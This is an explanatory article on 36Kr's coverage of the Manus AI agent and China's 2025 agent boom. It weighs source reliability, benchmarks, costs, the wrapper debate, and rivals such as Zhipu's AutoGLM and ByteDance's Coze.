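# 36Kr's coverage of Manus and China's 2025 AI agent boom

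## What is 36Kr, and what happened when Manus launched?

Manus is an AI agent, a program that tries to carry out a whole task rather than just advise on it. The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an early version in March 2025, and within a day it was the most discussed topic in China's AI industry. A boom in Chinese agents followed. 36Kr, a technology and business news outlet in Beijing, covered both Manus and its rivals. How reliable its articles are depends on what kind of outlet 36Kr is and who wrote them.

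### Who writes what appears on 36Kr

36Kr began as a website in December 2010 and has traded on Nasdaq since November 2019. Its *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that a foreign company files with American regulators, describes its users as mostly entrepreneurs, investors and others in the "New Economy", 36Kr's name for businesses that grow fast through new technology or new business models. The company claims 36.8 million followers across its accounts on Weixin (the Chinese version of WeChat), Weibo, Douyin and other platforms. A person who follows two of these accounts is counted twice.

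36Kr (2026) reported revenue of 227.9 million yuan for 2025, about $32.6 million, of which 179.7 million, or 79%, came from online advertising. The rest came from marketing and other services for companies, and from subscriptions. Advertising revenue grew by 5% in the second half of the year, which the company credited to strong demand from AI and high-tech firms. 36Kr therefore sells advertising to the industry it reports on. The client list on its website includes Tencent and Sequoia Capital. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, an early newsletter profile of the startup, names Tencent and Sequoia's Chinese arm as lead investors in Butterfly Effect. 36Kr says its writers choose and research their topics independently. These ties don't show that any client paid for favorable coverage of Manus, but they are relevant when judging an enthusiastic article.

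36Kr's AI reporters conduct interviews and publish under the name Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现), which has its own WeChat account. They are part of a content team that 36Kr puts at 98 people, including 42 writers. 36Kr published 165,452 pieces in 2025, or nearly eleven a day for each writer. Some were very short news flashes, and much of the rest must have come from the more than 2,262 outside media, research institutions and commentators whose work 36Kr may select, edit and post.

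36Kr's own journalists write and edit its staff articles. Its republished articles come from other outlets or accounts, and 36Kr carries them with permission. A republished article shows only that 36Kr's editors thought it worth running. Any scoop or mistake in it is the original outlet or account's.

Readers can distinguish 36Kr's staff articles from republished ones by the byline and the notice at the end. A staff article carries the name of a 36Kr journalist or team, while a republished one carries an outside name and its closing notice gives the source. If the notice credits a WeChat account, the reader also has to know whose account it is, because several 36Kr titles are themselves WeChat accounts, including Intelligent Emergence and Waves (暗涌), which covers investors.

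KrASIA, an English-language site in Singapore, is related to 36Kr, but its articles are not automatically 36Kr's reporting. It started in 2017 as 36Kr's first subsidiary abroad. In October 2019, KrASIA's *36Kr announces formation of overseas operation 36Kr Global* described the site's new parent as 36Kr's "overseas group company", but the ownership had already changed. According to 36Kr's securities filing, which is the better authority here, an investor named Lotus Walk subscribed for 51% of that parent in September 2019. 36Kr has since treated the parent as an associate, meaning a company in which it has a stake but not control.

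According to a notice at the foot of KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek startup Manus becomes China's latest AI darling*, the article first appeared on Nikkei Asia, and KrASIA carries it under 36Kr's partnership with Nikkei, the Japanese media group. The article leaves open whether claims like those about Manus would "turn out to be hype or reality". Nikkei deserves the credit for that caution, which was sensible in March 2025.

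### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot replies to messages. It can explain how to rank job applicants, but someone still has to open the files, compare the applicants and fill in the table. An AI agent uses a language model to plan the task and carry it out with tools such as a browser, files and code.

Butterfly Effect's launch video showed Manus screening résumés. *DeepSeek 过时了* (卷福同学, 2025), a post on a Chinese developers' site, describes the opening, in which the presenter sends Manus a compressed file of ten résumés and asks it to evaluate the candidates for an algorithm engineer job. Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down* (2025) describes the rest. Manus unpacks the file without being told to, reads the résumés and notes the important facts from each. The work runs on a remote computer, so the user can switch off his own machine and come back later.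 He can also interrupt with a new instruction, such as a further batch of résumés. At the end, Manus provides a ranking, details of the relevant candidates and the criteria it used, and it puts the result into a table if the user wants one.

Caixin's *How Will AI Agents Transform Everyday Work and Life* (2025) gives the number of résumés as fifteen, not ten. The presenter probably added five partway through, which would make both figures right.

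Unpacking the compressed file is a small step, but it shows the difference well. The user asked for an evaluation without mentioning the file, so Manus had to work out that it needed to open the file first, then use the contents in the next step. Butterfly Effect chose and filmed this demonstration, so it shows what the company meant the product to do, but not how often the product manages it.

### The people and the launch

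Butterfly Effect was new to most of the public, but its team had been building software for years. Xiao Hong, the founder and chief executive, had made tools for managing WeChat accounts and sold one of them before turning to language models in 2022. His first language-model product was Monica, a browser assistant. According to ChinaTalk, it began as a sort of "ChatGPT for Google" and soon offered all the major models in one place. Xiao aimed it at customers outside China because he thought that market was larger and easier to earn from. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had created the Mammoth browser as a teenager. Zhang Tao, who led product, had worked at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

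Early reports confused these details, with some calling the company Monica and others Manus AI. Cheng (2025) wrote in *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, that Xiao founded the company in 2015 and gave up his shares in December 2024. Those dates fit an older business of his, Nightingale Technology. ChinaTalk reports that Nightingale was founded in 2015, and Yicai Global, citing company records, dates his exit from it to December 2024.

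The preview came out on the evening of Wednesday 5 March 2025, though many accounts give 6 March, when most of China heard about it. It included a website and a four-minute video in English, in which Ji presented "the first general AI agent" and Manus sorted résumés, looked for property and analysed stocks. "Where other AI stop at generating ideas, Manus delivers results," he said. The claim to be first was questionable, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had already released agents that could operate a computer and browse the web.

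The video drew more than 370,000 views on X in about twenty hours, according to Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (2025). On 6 March Manus was trending on Weibo, and Chinese shares with some connection to AI agents jumped, several by the maximum the exchanges allow in a day. Manus was not the only cause of the rise. Alibaba had just released an open model with agent abilities, and the premier, Li Qiang, had promised more support for core technologies in his annual report to parliament on 5 March.

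At launch, the Manus website also featured results from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants with three levels of difficulty. A chart showed Manus ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research, a research agent released only the month before, at all three levels. The company reported the result itself and said it had tested Manus in the same configuration that customers would use. That is good practice if true, since a specially tuned version could score higher than the one on sale. But outsiders had little means of repeating the test. Hardly any of them had access to Manus, and Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, that Butterfly Effect had published no detailed paper and released neither code nor model weights.

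Others still overstated the claim when they repeated it. TechNode's *China's AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (2025) reported the record scores as fact. Cheng correctly attributed them to the company but said Manus beat "OpenAI's models", when the chart compared it with one OpenAI product on one benchmark.

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had unsettled Silicon Valley with a model that competed with American ones and, by its own account, cost a fraction as much to develop. About six weeks later the press was ready for a similar story, and Global Times asked in a headline whether Manus was it. The public reaction was comparable, since a little-known Chinese team had again caused a sudden sensation and prompted worried questions about the American lead. The achievements were much less alike. DeepSeek had built a foundation model, a large general-purpose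 model that other products can be built on, while Butterfly Effect had built Manus on top of models from Anthropic and Alibaba.

Almost nobody could use Manus at first. Access required an invitation code, and Yicai Global found on 6 March that only a handful of developers seemed to have one. Everyone else could join a waiting list through a form on the website. Most people in the national debate about Manus in its first days were therefore discussing a video of it. Those who did get in often found the service slow, and Rai and colleagues heard from users whose tasks crashed before finishing.

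### What the invitation codes cost, and why there were so few

The resale prices became a story of their own, and it is the part of the launch where the reporting is shakiest.

Global Times, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that codes were priced at 999 to 50,000 yuan (about $137 to $6,900) on a second-hand marketplace. Few people were selling, and some refused to haggle. About an hour and a half earlier, Cheng had written that codes were "being resold for nearly 100,000 yuan" on Xianyu, a resale site. ChinaTalk reported listings at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan and wondered whether anybody had paid that much. By 11 March, the top figure in the post by 卷福同学 had reached one million yuan, but sellers can list a code at any price, so the figure doesn't show that anyone paid it.

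These could all be real asking prices, but some reports describe them as sales. Wu, in *Manus*, an article for Jiemian News, wrote that people were reselling codes for tens of thousands of yuan. Tian, in *Butterfly Effect launched its autonomous agent Manus*, went further and wrote that codes "sold for over $14,000". At the exchange rate of the time, 100,000 yuan was a little under $14,000, so Tian's figure looks very much like the top listing, converted, rounded up and reported as a sale. None of these reports names a buyer or documents a completed transaction, so the 100,000 yuan figure is evidence only of what a seller hoped to get. Some codes probably did sell, since people were eager and 999 yuan is not an absurd price for a novelty.

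These prices could lead people to suspect that the company kept codes scarce on purpose. Some Chinese AI practitioners told the news site The Paper that the publicity was overheated. ChinaTalk saw the high-profile, invitation-only launch as partly a strategy, because Xiao's business depends on very wide adoption and the launch included a polished video and early access for selected YouTubers and Twitter influencers. It also said that a shortage of computing power was certainly a factor.

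Zhang Tao replied on 6 March that the company had never opened a paid channel for codes or spent money on marketing. The team had expected a modest update to a product in progress and, as quoted by Wu, "only allocated demo-level server resources". In another post, he asked for patience with a startup of a few dozen people and said he hoped to admit more people from the waiting list soon.

His account of the servers is believable. Users with no reason to protect the company complained of slowness and crashes, which are common signs of too little capacity. Agents are also expensive to run because one request can set off a long series of model calls, and Wu cites an estimate of about $2 per task. If the company had been holding back spare capacity to look exclusive, the users it admitted should have had fewer problems.

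A shortage explains why there were few invitation codes, but giving some of the first ones to people with large audiences was a choice about publicity. Butterfly Effect could have done this with no marketing budget, since codes cost nothing to hand out. The company most likely planned for attention abroad, got far more in China than its servers could handle, and then had to ration access. People no longer had a reason to buy resold codes once the company opened Manus to everyone in May 2025.

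## How well did Manus work, and was it only a wrapper?

On 16 March 2025, eleven days after the launch, 36Kr published a staff article in which the journalist Deng Yongyi used Manus as an "intern", giving it the kind of jobs a reporter might give a junior colleague. This was a better test than the launch video, for which Butterfly Effect had chosen the tasks itself.

### 36Kr's intern trial

Manus did some of the work quickly, delivering five news items in nine minutes. It also cut a transcript of about 28,000 words to 3,800. That is ample for a summary, but an editor who wants to quote the speaker would be missing about six-sevenths of the material.

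Deng also gave Manus other jobs, including a long company profile, a video task and a table of the prices that AI developers charge for their models. The table took three hours. Deng compared Manus on this job with OpenAI's Deep Research, which Butterfly Effect said Manus had beaten on GAIA. Developers publish their prices, so a person could probably have filled in the table by hand in less time. A slow agent can still be useful if the user does something else while it runs, but much of the benefit disappears if the user then has to check every cell.

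Single runs like these can show that a task is possible and turn up failures that a company would leave out of its own demonstration, but they can't show how often an agent succeeds or fails. If an agent succeeds seven times in ten, about three in ten reporters who try it once will see it fail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results can vary between runs. It tested coding agents on four scientific tasks under 432 configurations, changing the model, time limit, instructions and other settings, and repeated the runs. About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The study didn't test Manus, and newsroom work differs from genomics, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but it is a good reason not to rank two products on one price table.

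The same study found that the information given to the agent mattered more than the size of the model or the time allowed. Deng's results therefore partly reflect the information Deng provided.

Manus was also short of servers in March 2025, so the three hours may include time the agent spent waiting for a server as well as time it spent working. The delay affected anyone using the product that month, but it is weak evidence about the agent's design.

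Other early users had mixed opinions, as one would expect from single trials. Rai and colleagues quoted Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher, who praised the "great quality outcomes" but found Manus slower than Deep Research. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product", and some users caught factual mistakes. According to BGR, Manus failed to make a restaurant reservation for the technology site TechCrunch, then spent half an hour on a video game before returning an error. The company behind Manus replied that the closed test was meant to stress the system and find its faults.

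Later versions of Manus were put through larger tests. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Manus ranked first of the six agents in the main results, but the judges accepted its work on only six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

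Manus did much better on everyday tasks. *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, such as planning a conference trip or finding the cheapest way to buy a phone from a table of carrier plans. Manus 1.5, tested in December 2025, scored 0.645 out of 1. Genspark, another independent agent, scored 0.635, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent scored 0.626. Manus had the best marks for factual accuracy and the worst for obeying instructions about what not to do.

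Those margins are too thin to call Manus the winner. An AI model marked the answers, and in a check it agreed with human markers on 80.1% of the scoring points. The test also comes from xbench, a project of HongShan, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia and an investor in Butterfly Effect. It is reasonable to conclude only that Manus was among the leading general agents on everyday work by the end of 2025.

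### How Manus works

A language model on its own has no memory between calls. An agent adds a harness, which is software that runs the model in a loop, passes the model's instructions to tools and selects the model's input at each step. Most of Butterfly Effect's own work is in the harness.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an essay on the company's website, describes how Manus operates. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then picks one action, such as opening a web page or running a command. A virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a remote server, carries out the action and returns the result. The harness, the software around the model, adds the action and its result to the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next decision. The model then picks another action, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.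 The model doesn't need a complete plan at the start because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A typical task takes around 50 of these actions.

A model can lose track of what the user asked for over fifty steps, so Manus keeps a task list in a file called todo.md. It updates the list and ticks off items as it goes, which also shows the user some progress. Models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long context, and rewriting the list moves the remaining goals to the end, where the model is more likely to take account of them.

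Manus also uses files as memory. A few web pages and PDFs can fill the context, and long contexts cost more and make models less accurate. Manus can therefore drop the text of a web page or document and keep only its web address or its location on the virtual machine, then fetch the text again if it needs it later. Summarizing the text would also save space, but would permanently lose any details left out.

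Manus leaves failed actions and their error messages in the context, which makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake. When a tool is unavailable, the harness blocks the model from choosing it but leaves its description in place, because a model is more prone to errors when earlier steps mention a tool that no longer exists.

In March, Butterfly Effect's launch video showcased Manus sorting résumés. Four months later, Ji, the company's chief scientist, also used this task as an example of how agents go wrong. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. This can lead it to overgeneralize and sometimes invent facts. To prevent this, Butterfly Effect adds small variations in wording and format.

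The company had replaced its agent framework four times by July 2025, and Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, runs on another new one called Cascade. 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026), citing the company's blog, reported that in one test configuration Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, finished 28.2% sooner and cost 32% less to run. Version 2.0 also offers a cloud computer that stays on around the clock and can start a task in response to an outside event, such as a new email.

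### What a complex task costs

Model developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Deng's article said a complex Manus task used about a million tokens. Most of those tokens are the same text processed repeatedly.

Suppose a task takes 50 calls and the context grows steadily from almost nothing to 40,000 tokens. The model then reads an average of 20,000 tokens per call, or a million in total. Only 40,000 of those tokens are new, and the other 960,000 are repeats from earlier calls. Ji gives a ratio of about 100 input tokens to one output token, so the model would write about 10,000 tokens in this example.

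In March 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet and $15 per million output tokens. It charged only $0.30 per million for input it could take from a cache, a store of the calculations it had already done on the same text. If Claude Sonnet did all the work, the bill would look like this:

| Part of the task | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 960,000 repeated input tokens | $2.88 | $0.29 |
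| 40,000 new input tokens | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 10,000 output tokens | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | $3.15 | $0.56 |

Caching cuts the cost by more than four-fifths. The second column is a best case because it assumes every repeated token comes from the cache and ignores a small surcharge for storing text there. Neither column includes the cost of the virtual machine. Manus also used other models for some of its work, probably at lower prices. The estimate of about $2 per task that circulated at the launch is plausible, since it falls between the two totals.

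The discount applies only when the beginning of the context is identical to that of the previous call. If one token changes, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price. Ji gives the example of a developer who puts the time, to the second, at the top of the instructions, which changes the opening on every call and loses nearly all of the savings. For the same reason, Manus adds to its context without editing earlier steps. These prices help explain why Ji calls the share of input that comes from the cache the most important single measure for an agent in commercial use.

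### The wrapper dispute

A wrapper is a product built around another company's model. Chinese critics pejoratively call this 套壳, which 36Kr's English pages translate as "shell" or "shelling". 36Kr republished two articles relevant to this debate, one from the business outlet Jia Bin Shang Xue and one from the magazine China Entrepreneur. The opinions in them are those of the outlets, not of 36Kr's reporters.

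Manus was called a wrapper because it ran on other companies' models, which nobody disputes. Rai and colleagues reported that Ji said on X on 10 March 2025 that Manus used Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, so Butterfly Effect had trained models but had not built a foundation model. It still hadn't by October 2026, when Huo Ruyun described it as a company that got its start by using Claude, in *大厂夹缝中的Manus* (2026), a column on the technology site DoNews.

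Manus is clearly a wrapper in that sense, but people disagree about whether it is only a wrapper. If its harness adds nothing, the same model should perform equally well in another harness.

*Remote Labor Index* comes close to testing whether Manus was only a wrapper. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in a harness that the testers supplied, completed 2.1%. That is six projects against five, a difference that could easily be luck. Judges also compared the agents' work in pairs to produce chess-style ratings, which use far more of the evidence because they give credit for partial success. Manus was rated 509 and Sonnet 4.5 was rated 441, which means that judges would prefer Manus's work about 60% of the time. This suggests that Manus's engineering adds something useful but modest, though the comparison isn't clean because Manus may have been running a different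 model or several.

Two other results support the general point that harnesses matter. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two harnesses, and it completed 1.7% of projects in one and 0.8% in the other, though the numbers are again tiny (four projects against two). Wiedmann and colleagues have stronger evidence. They found that asking an agent to check its work barely changed how it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behavior substantially. Butterfly Effect's defenders make roughly the same argument about its engineering, that a better prompt is no substitute for a better system.

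Critics also said that Manus was easy to copy. A team released an open-source version called OpenManus on the night of the launch, according to a developer's post on the Chinese site 51CTO, *Manus 技术架构设计剖析和复刻落地实现* (2025). The developer then built another copy, using OpenManus's code and what were said to be Manus's leaked instructions. The post is a weak source on quality, but it shows that the basic loop was not secret. Ji later described much of the design publicly.

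Copying the loop doesn't reproduce everything that makes it reliable, such as the knowledge of which text to keep and how to avoid breaking the cache. The first version wasn't enough, and Butterfly Effect had to rebuild it four times. "Easily copied" was an exaggeration on the night of the launch, but that kind of lead doesn't last long. By December 2025, nine months later, rivals had comparable products, and Genspark was within a hundredth of a point of Manus on *AgentIF-OneDay*.

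Dependence on suppliers seems to me the most serious part of the charge.

Anthropic sells Claude to Butterfly Effect and also competes with it by offering its own agents. Anthropic could raise its prices or restrict access. It also sets the caching discount, without which the task in the table would cost more than five times as much.

Ji responds that Manus deliberately chose to rely on other companies' models. Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier startup, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant "overnight". Manus therefore keeps its harness separate from the model so that it can benefit from each better model that comes out. If progress in models is a rising tide, Ji writes, Manus should be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed". Zhipu, which builds foundation models itself, also held that products should be thin layers over them.

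This is a good argument against training a foundation model at a startup of a few dozen people. Using other companies' models also protects Manus if one supplier falls behind, because it can switch to another. The argument is less convincing as a reason to expect Manus to stay ahead, since better models also help its competitors, including the suppliers' own agents. *AgentIF-OneDay* found that agents built on other companies' models performed about as well as the ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained specifically for such work. It attributed this to basic agent skills having become a commodity, already present in the leading models. That is encouraging for a small company trying to match OpenAI, but it may also make it easier for new competitors to catch up with Manus.

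Manus can still be defended on its product design. Huo argues that Manus sells execution, and that its customers want the job finished and don't care whether Claude or GPT is behind it. This is probably true of most customers, and Manus did package the browser, the files and the remote computer in a form that people without technical training could use. Butterfly Effect's later revenue shows that there was demand for this, but not whether the technology was original, because a well-designed wrapper can also sell well.

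### A general agent or a specialised one

The China Entrepreneur article also discusses the choice between general and specialised agents. A general agent like Manus accepts almost any task a person can do on a computer. A specialised agent handles one kind of work, such as contracts or accounts, and its makers can build in the relevant data, procedures and checks.

Xiao Hong has defended the general-purpose approach by comparing it to selling computers. Xiao says people buy a computer mainly for work but would find it dull if it couldn't also play videos and games. One machine serves all these purposes, so its maker doesn't have to guess which one a customer will want.

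The comparison leaves out how much an agent's performance depends on knowledge of the task. In the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the most helpful setting gave the agent a full recipe for the specific task. A specialised product can include that recipe, but a general agent has to work it out or get it from the user, and most users won't know they need to supply it.

One risk of specialisation is that general models catch up. In one of the same study's four tasks, a set of astronomy questions, the specialist astronomy model provided was weaker than the general model running the agent, so the agent's best choice was to ignore it. On the other three tasks, which involved galaxy images and genetic sequences, the specialist models were still better. A specialised agent is therefore safer if its advantage comes from data or tools that a general model lacks, rather than only from knowledge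 that the next general model may absorb.

In October 2026, 张 reported in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that some observers saw the room for independent general agents shrinking, as OpenAI and Anthropic built agent abilities into their main products and open-source projects kept improving. Manus competes most directly with its suppliers on general tasks, where a customer who already pays for ChatGPT or Claude has the least reason to buy a second subscription.

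## How did 36Kr cover AutoGLM and the other Chinese agents?

On 29 November 2024, more than three months before Manus launched, 36Kr published a staff article about AutoGLM, a family of agents that operate phones, websites and computers through their screens. Deng Yongyi, who later tried Manus as an "intern", wrote the article. AutoGLM's developer is Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds its own foundation models and now also uses the name Z.ai.

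### A phone agent from 2024

Deng reported that AutoGLM sent a red envelope, a gift of money, worth 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) in response to a voice command, and that it worked through a 54-step shopping task.

A year later, AutoGLM's developers wrote in a history of the project that the red envelope was the first an AI had ever sent, a claim nobody can check. They also wrote that AutoGLM had sent it without a script or an internal connection to the payment software. The second claim matters more, because scripts that tap fixed points on a screen are old technology.

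The shopping task was harder, since errors add up over 54 steps. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish about 58% of such tasks. At 95% per step, it would finish about 6%. A successful run suggests that the agent was very accurate or could correct itself, unless Zhipu chose a run that had gone well.

Zhipu's developers started work in April 2023, and they admit that their earliest versions often made meaningless taps or got stuck in loops. They released the first AutoGLM in October 2024.

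### Reading the screen, and getting permission

Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a company publishes for other software to use. If a food delivery app had an API for orders, an agent could send it the dish and the address and receive a confirmation. An API is fast and doesn't depend on what the app looks like, but the company has to offer one, and many Chinese companies were reluctant to. Caixin found in June 2025 that important applications were still missing from the shared systems for connecting agents to software, largely because of business rivalry.

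A screen-operating agent doesn't need an API. It takes a screenshot, decides what to do, taps or types, then takes another screenshot to see what happened. This is difficult because designers made these screens for people. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026) points out that layouts differ between devices, buttons move, and an agent often has to interpret an image to know what an action will do.

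Models of the time often identified the right button to press but gave the wrong position for it. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) described Zhipu's solution, which divided the work between a planner and a grounder. The planner describes the target in words, such as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and the grounder converts the description into coordinates, such as 823 across and 684 down. The researchers tested this on a set of web tasks with OpenAI's models as planners. The score of GPT-4o, working from screenshots, rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, and that of the older GPT-4 Vision rose from 18.8% to 36.4%.

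Zhipu also trained its own planners. A small model trained to copy about 1,000 expert demonstrations reached only 22.4% on the same tasks, partly because demonstrations without mistakes don't show how to recover from them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When the model failed a task, the system generated easier and harder versions for it to practice on.

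The main results of the 2024 paper were:

| Test | AutoGLM | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 165 web tasks (VAB-WebArena-Lite) | 55.2% | GPT-4o 18.2% |
| 200 restaurant bookings on OpenTable | 96.2% | GPT-4o 62.6%, Agent Q 81.7% |
| Android phone tasks (AndroidLab) | 36.2% | GPT-4o 31.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.0% |
| Common tasks in seven Chinese apps | 89.7% | No comparison |

The large leads on the web are less impressive than they look, because Zhipu had trained AutoGLM in those environments and OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-4o for them. On AndroidLab the lead was only five points. The 89.7% comes from people judging AutoGLM on real phones, which is a good test, but Zhipu chose the tasks, and they were everyday ones such as ordering a coconut latte. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the figures still show where a Chinese agent stood four months before Manus.

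Besides the problem of accuracy, an app's owner can try to keep agents out. An agent may skip the advertisements and recommendations that the owner earns money from, and it can be hard to distinguish from a fraudster's bot. The *AutoGLM* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, records that AutoGLM appears to use a computer like a human, with nothing in its requests to identify it as an agent.

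By 2026 this had become a serious obstacle for phones with built-in agents. That July, ZTE presented one running ByteDance's Doubao assistant, and StepFun and Honor showed similar devices, according to Popa (2026) in *China is rebuilding the smartphone around AI agents*. ByteDance then gave app owners a protocol for declaring what an agent may do on their screens, described in TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026), and promised to respect a refusal. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that the apps had "mostly not yet" agreed. Screen agents had offered a way to operate apps without an API, but their makers still ended up asking the app owners for permission.

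### AutoGLM Rumination and Zhang Peng's argument

On 31 March 2025, less than four weeks after the Manus launch, 36Kr published a staff article by Zhou Xinyu on AutoGLM Rumination (沉思), a research agent that 36Kr's English pages call "Contemplation". Unlike Manus, it ran on three of its developer's own models.

Zhou compared how the two agents handled the same request, for a game of Pac-Man. This was fairer than comparing each company's best demonstration. But Pac-Man is a poor test of a research agent, because examples of its code are all over the internet and a model can write a version without researching anything. Zhipu also said that Rumination was a preview, so the article is not a review of a finished product.

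Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, argued that engineering around a model is a temporary compromise. Developers add planning steps, checklists and special tools to make up for what a model can't yet do, and a better model should make many of them unnecessary. The argument suits a company that sells models, but there is some evidence for it, since Butterfly Effect kept having to rebuild its harness.

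In Zhipu's own paper, separating the planner from the grounder nearly doubled GPT-4 Vision's score without any change to the model. A customer who wants a task done this year benefits from this compromise even if next year's model doesn't need it. Some of the engineering also deals with problems outside the model. A smarter model may be better at closing an advertisement, but it still can't log in to an account without the user's password or make an unwilling company accept agents in its app.

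### From a phone in the cloud to open code

In August 2025 Zhipu moved AutoGLM to a cloud phone, a virtual phone that runs on a remote server. AutoGLM's developers said they didn't want an agent acting recklessly on someone's real phone or personal WeChat account. On the virtual phone, people can replay, check and interrupt its actions.

36Kr republished two very different articles about this version. One, from QbitAI, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, was enthusiastic. In the other, Silicon Star Pro tested the version and ran into pop-up advertisements and login failures.

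Silicon Star Pro's article is the more useful of the two because the failures it describes are specific and make sense given AutoGLM's design. The developers had listed pop-ups and advertisements among the obstacles they were training AutoGLM to get past. The login trouble comes partly from using a cloud phone. Unlike a person's own phone, which is already signed in to most of their apps, a new virtual phone isn't signed in to any, and security systems check for unfamiliar devices.

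The AI Agent Index describes AutoGLM as it was in December 2025. The service was free. It needed the user's input for steps such as payments and logins, and users could stop the agent at any time or take over its screen to enter a password. The index found no published evaluation of the product's risks and no outside audit, a significant gap for an agent that can access people's accounts.

Zhipu released an open version on 8 December 2025, according to the project page by Liu, Qin and colleagues. TechNode reported that it could handle the main functions of more than 50 popular Chinese apps, including WeChat and Taobao, and that users could run it on their own machines or in the cloud. The model and code are both free, under licenses that allow commercial use. The model has the same design as an earlier Zhipu model with about nine billion parameters, small enough to run on one powerful graphics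 card. A description hosted by FriendliAI says the agent asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and leaves logins and verification codes to the user.

The developers gave privacy as one reason for the release. They wrote that they did not want to hold people's chats, payments and photos, and a company that runs the agent itself can keep this data. They also worried that a few manufacturers would control how agents use phones. Zhipu probably had a commercial motive too, since developers who build on its free model may later pay for a larger one.

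The open version was still available in June 2026, though development seems to have slowed. RepoPilot's *Open-AutoGLM* (2026), an automatically generated report, found that the code had last been changed two months earlier. Meanwhile, Zhipu was investing heavily in models, as Zhang's argument would suggest. TechNode reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had raised around $5 billion for its next generation of models.

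### ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba

ByteDance began testing Coze Space on 18 April 2025. It can act on a request directly or first write a plan for the user to approve, and it works with documents and spreadsheets in Lark, ByteDance's office software. The best early test was done by the Chinese outlet LatePost rather than 36Kr, and KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta* is an English adaptation of LatePost's article. LatePost asked for American tariff rates on goods such as T-shirts, sneakers and antibiotics. Coze Space got two right and gave outdated rates for the rest, and OpenAI's Deep Research did only slightly better. A specialized stock agent took about 40 minutes to write a report on how tariffs would affect the battery maker CATL. The report was mostly accurate but contained a few invented details. TechNode's *TikTok’s owner ByteDance launches internal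 beta for Coze Space* (2025) reports that ByteDance tested six Chinese models and chose a group led by its own Doubao 1.5 Pro, after finding that DeepSeek-R1 was weak at using tools.

36Kr did have an important story about Coze in August 2026, when Intelligent Emergence reported that ByteDance was moving the whole Coze team into Doubao. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动整合AI办公产品* (2026) relayed the news with credit on 24 August. ByteDance didn't deny the report and said the change would coordinate its products and technology better, while existing users would keep what they had. The next day, it launched Doubao Work, a single brand for its office agents. By then Coze had reached version 3.0 and become a platform on which teams work with AI, according to 财经杂志's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026). In December, TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reported that companies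 could now create shared agents in Doubao Work. Coze has therefore survived mainly as part of a larger product.

Baidu's Miaoda does a narrower job. It builds applications from descriptions in ordinary language, so the user doesn't have to write code. In the summer of 2025, Zhou wrote an article for 36Kr that covered Xinxiang, Baidu's general agent and a closer rival to Manus. In KrASIA's translated and adapted version, *Chinese AI agents made a splash in 2025*, a source familiar with Xinxiang said that few people used it each day and that Baidu had scaled back its investment after only three months. A Baidu employee complained that policy restrictions kept the team from using Claude or Gemini, and that working around this was exhausting. These accounts are anonymous, but the disadvantage they describe is real. Manus could choose Claude because it served customers abroad, while Baidu was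 limited to models it could use in China.

Alibaba turned Quark, its search and browser app, into a broader AI assistant in March 2025. The app uses Alibaba's Qwen models to handle questions, searches and longer tasks from one input box. Quark already had a large audience, so Alibaba didn't need invitation codes to attract interest. Alibaba's Qwen team also worked with Butterfly Effect on a Chinese version of Manus, but the startup later abandoned that version. In August 2026, Alibaba combined three office agents into a new product, Qianwen Office. 北京商报's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026) lists them as QoderWork, which handles files on the user's computer, MuleRun, which runs long tasks in the cloud, and Wukong, which connects to workplace messaging.

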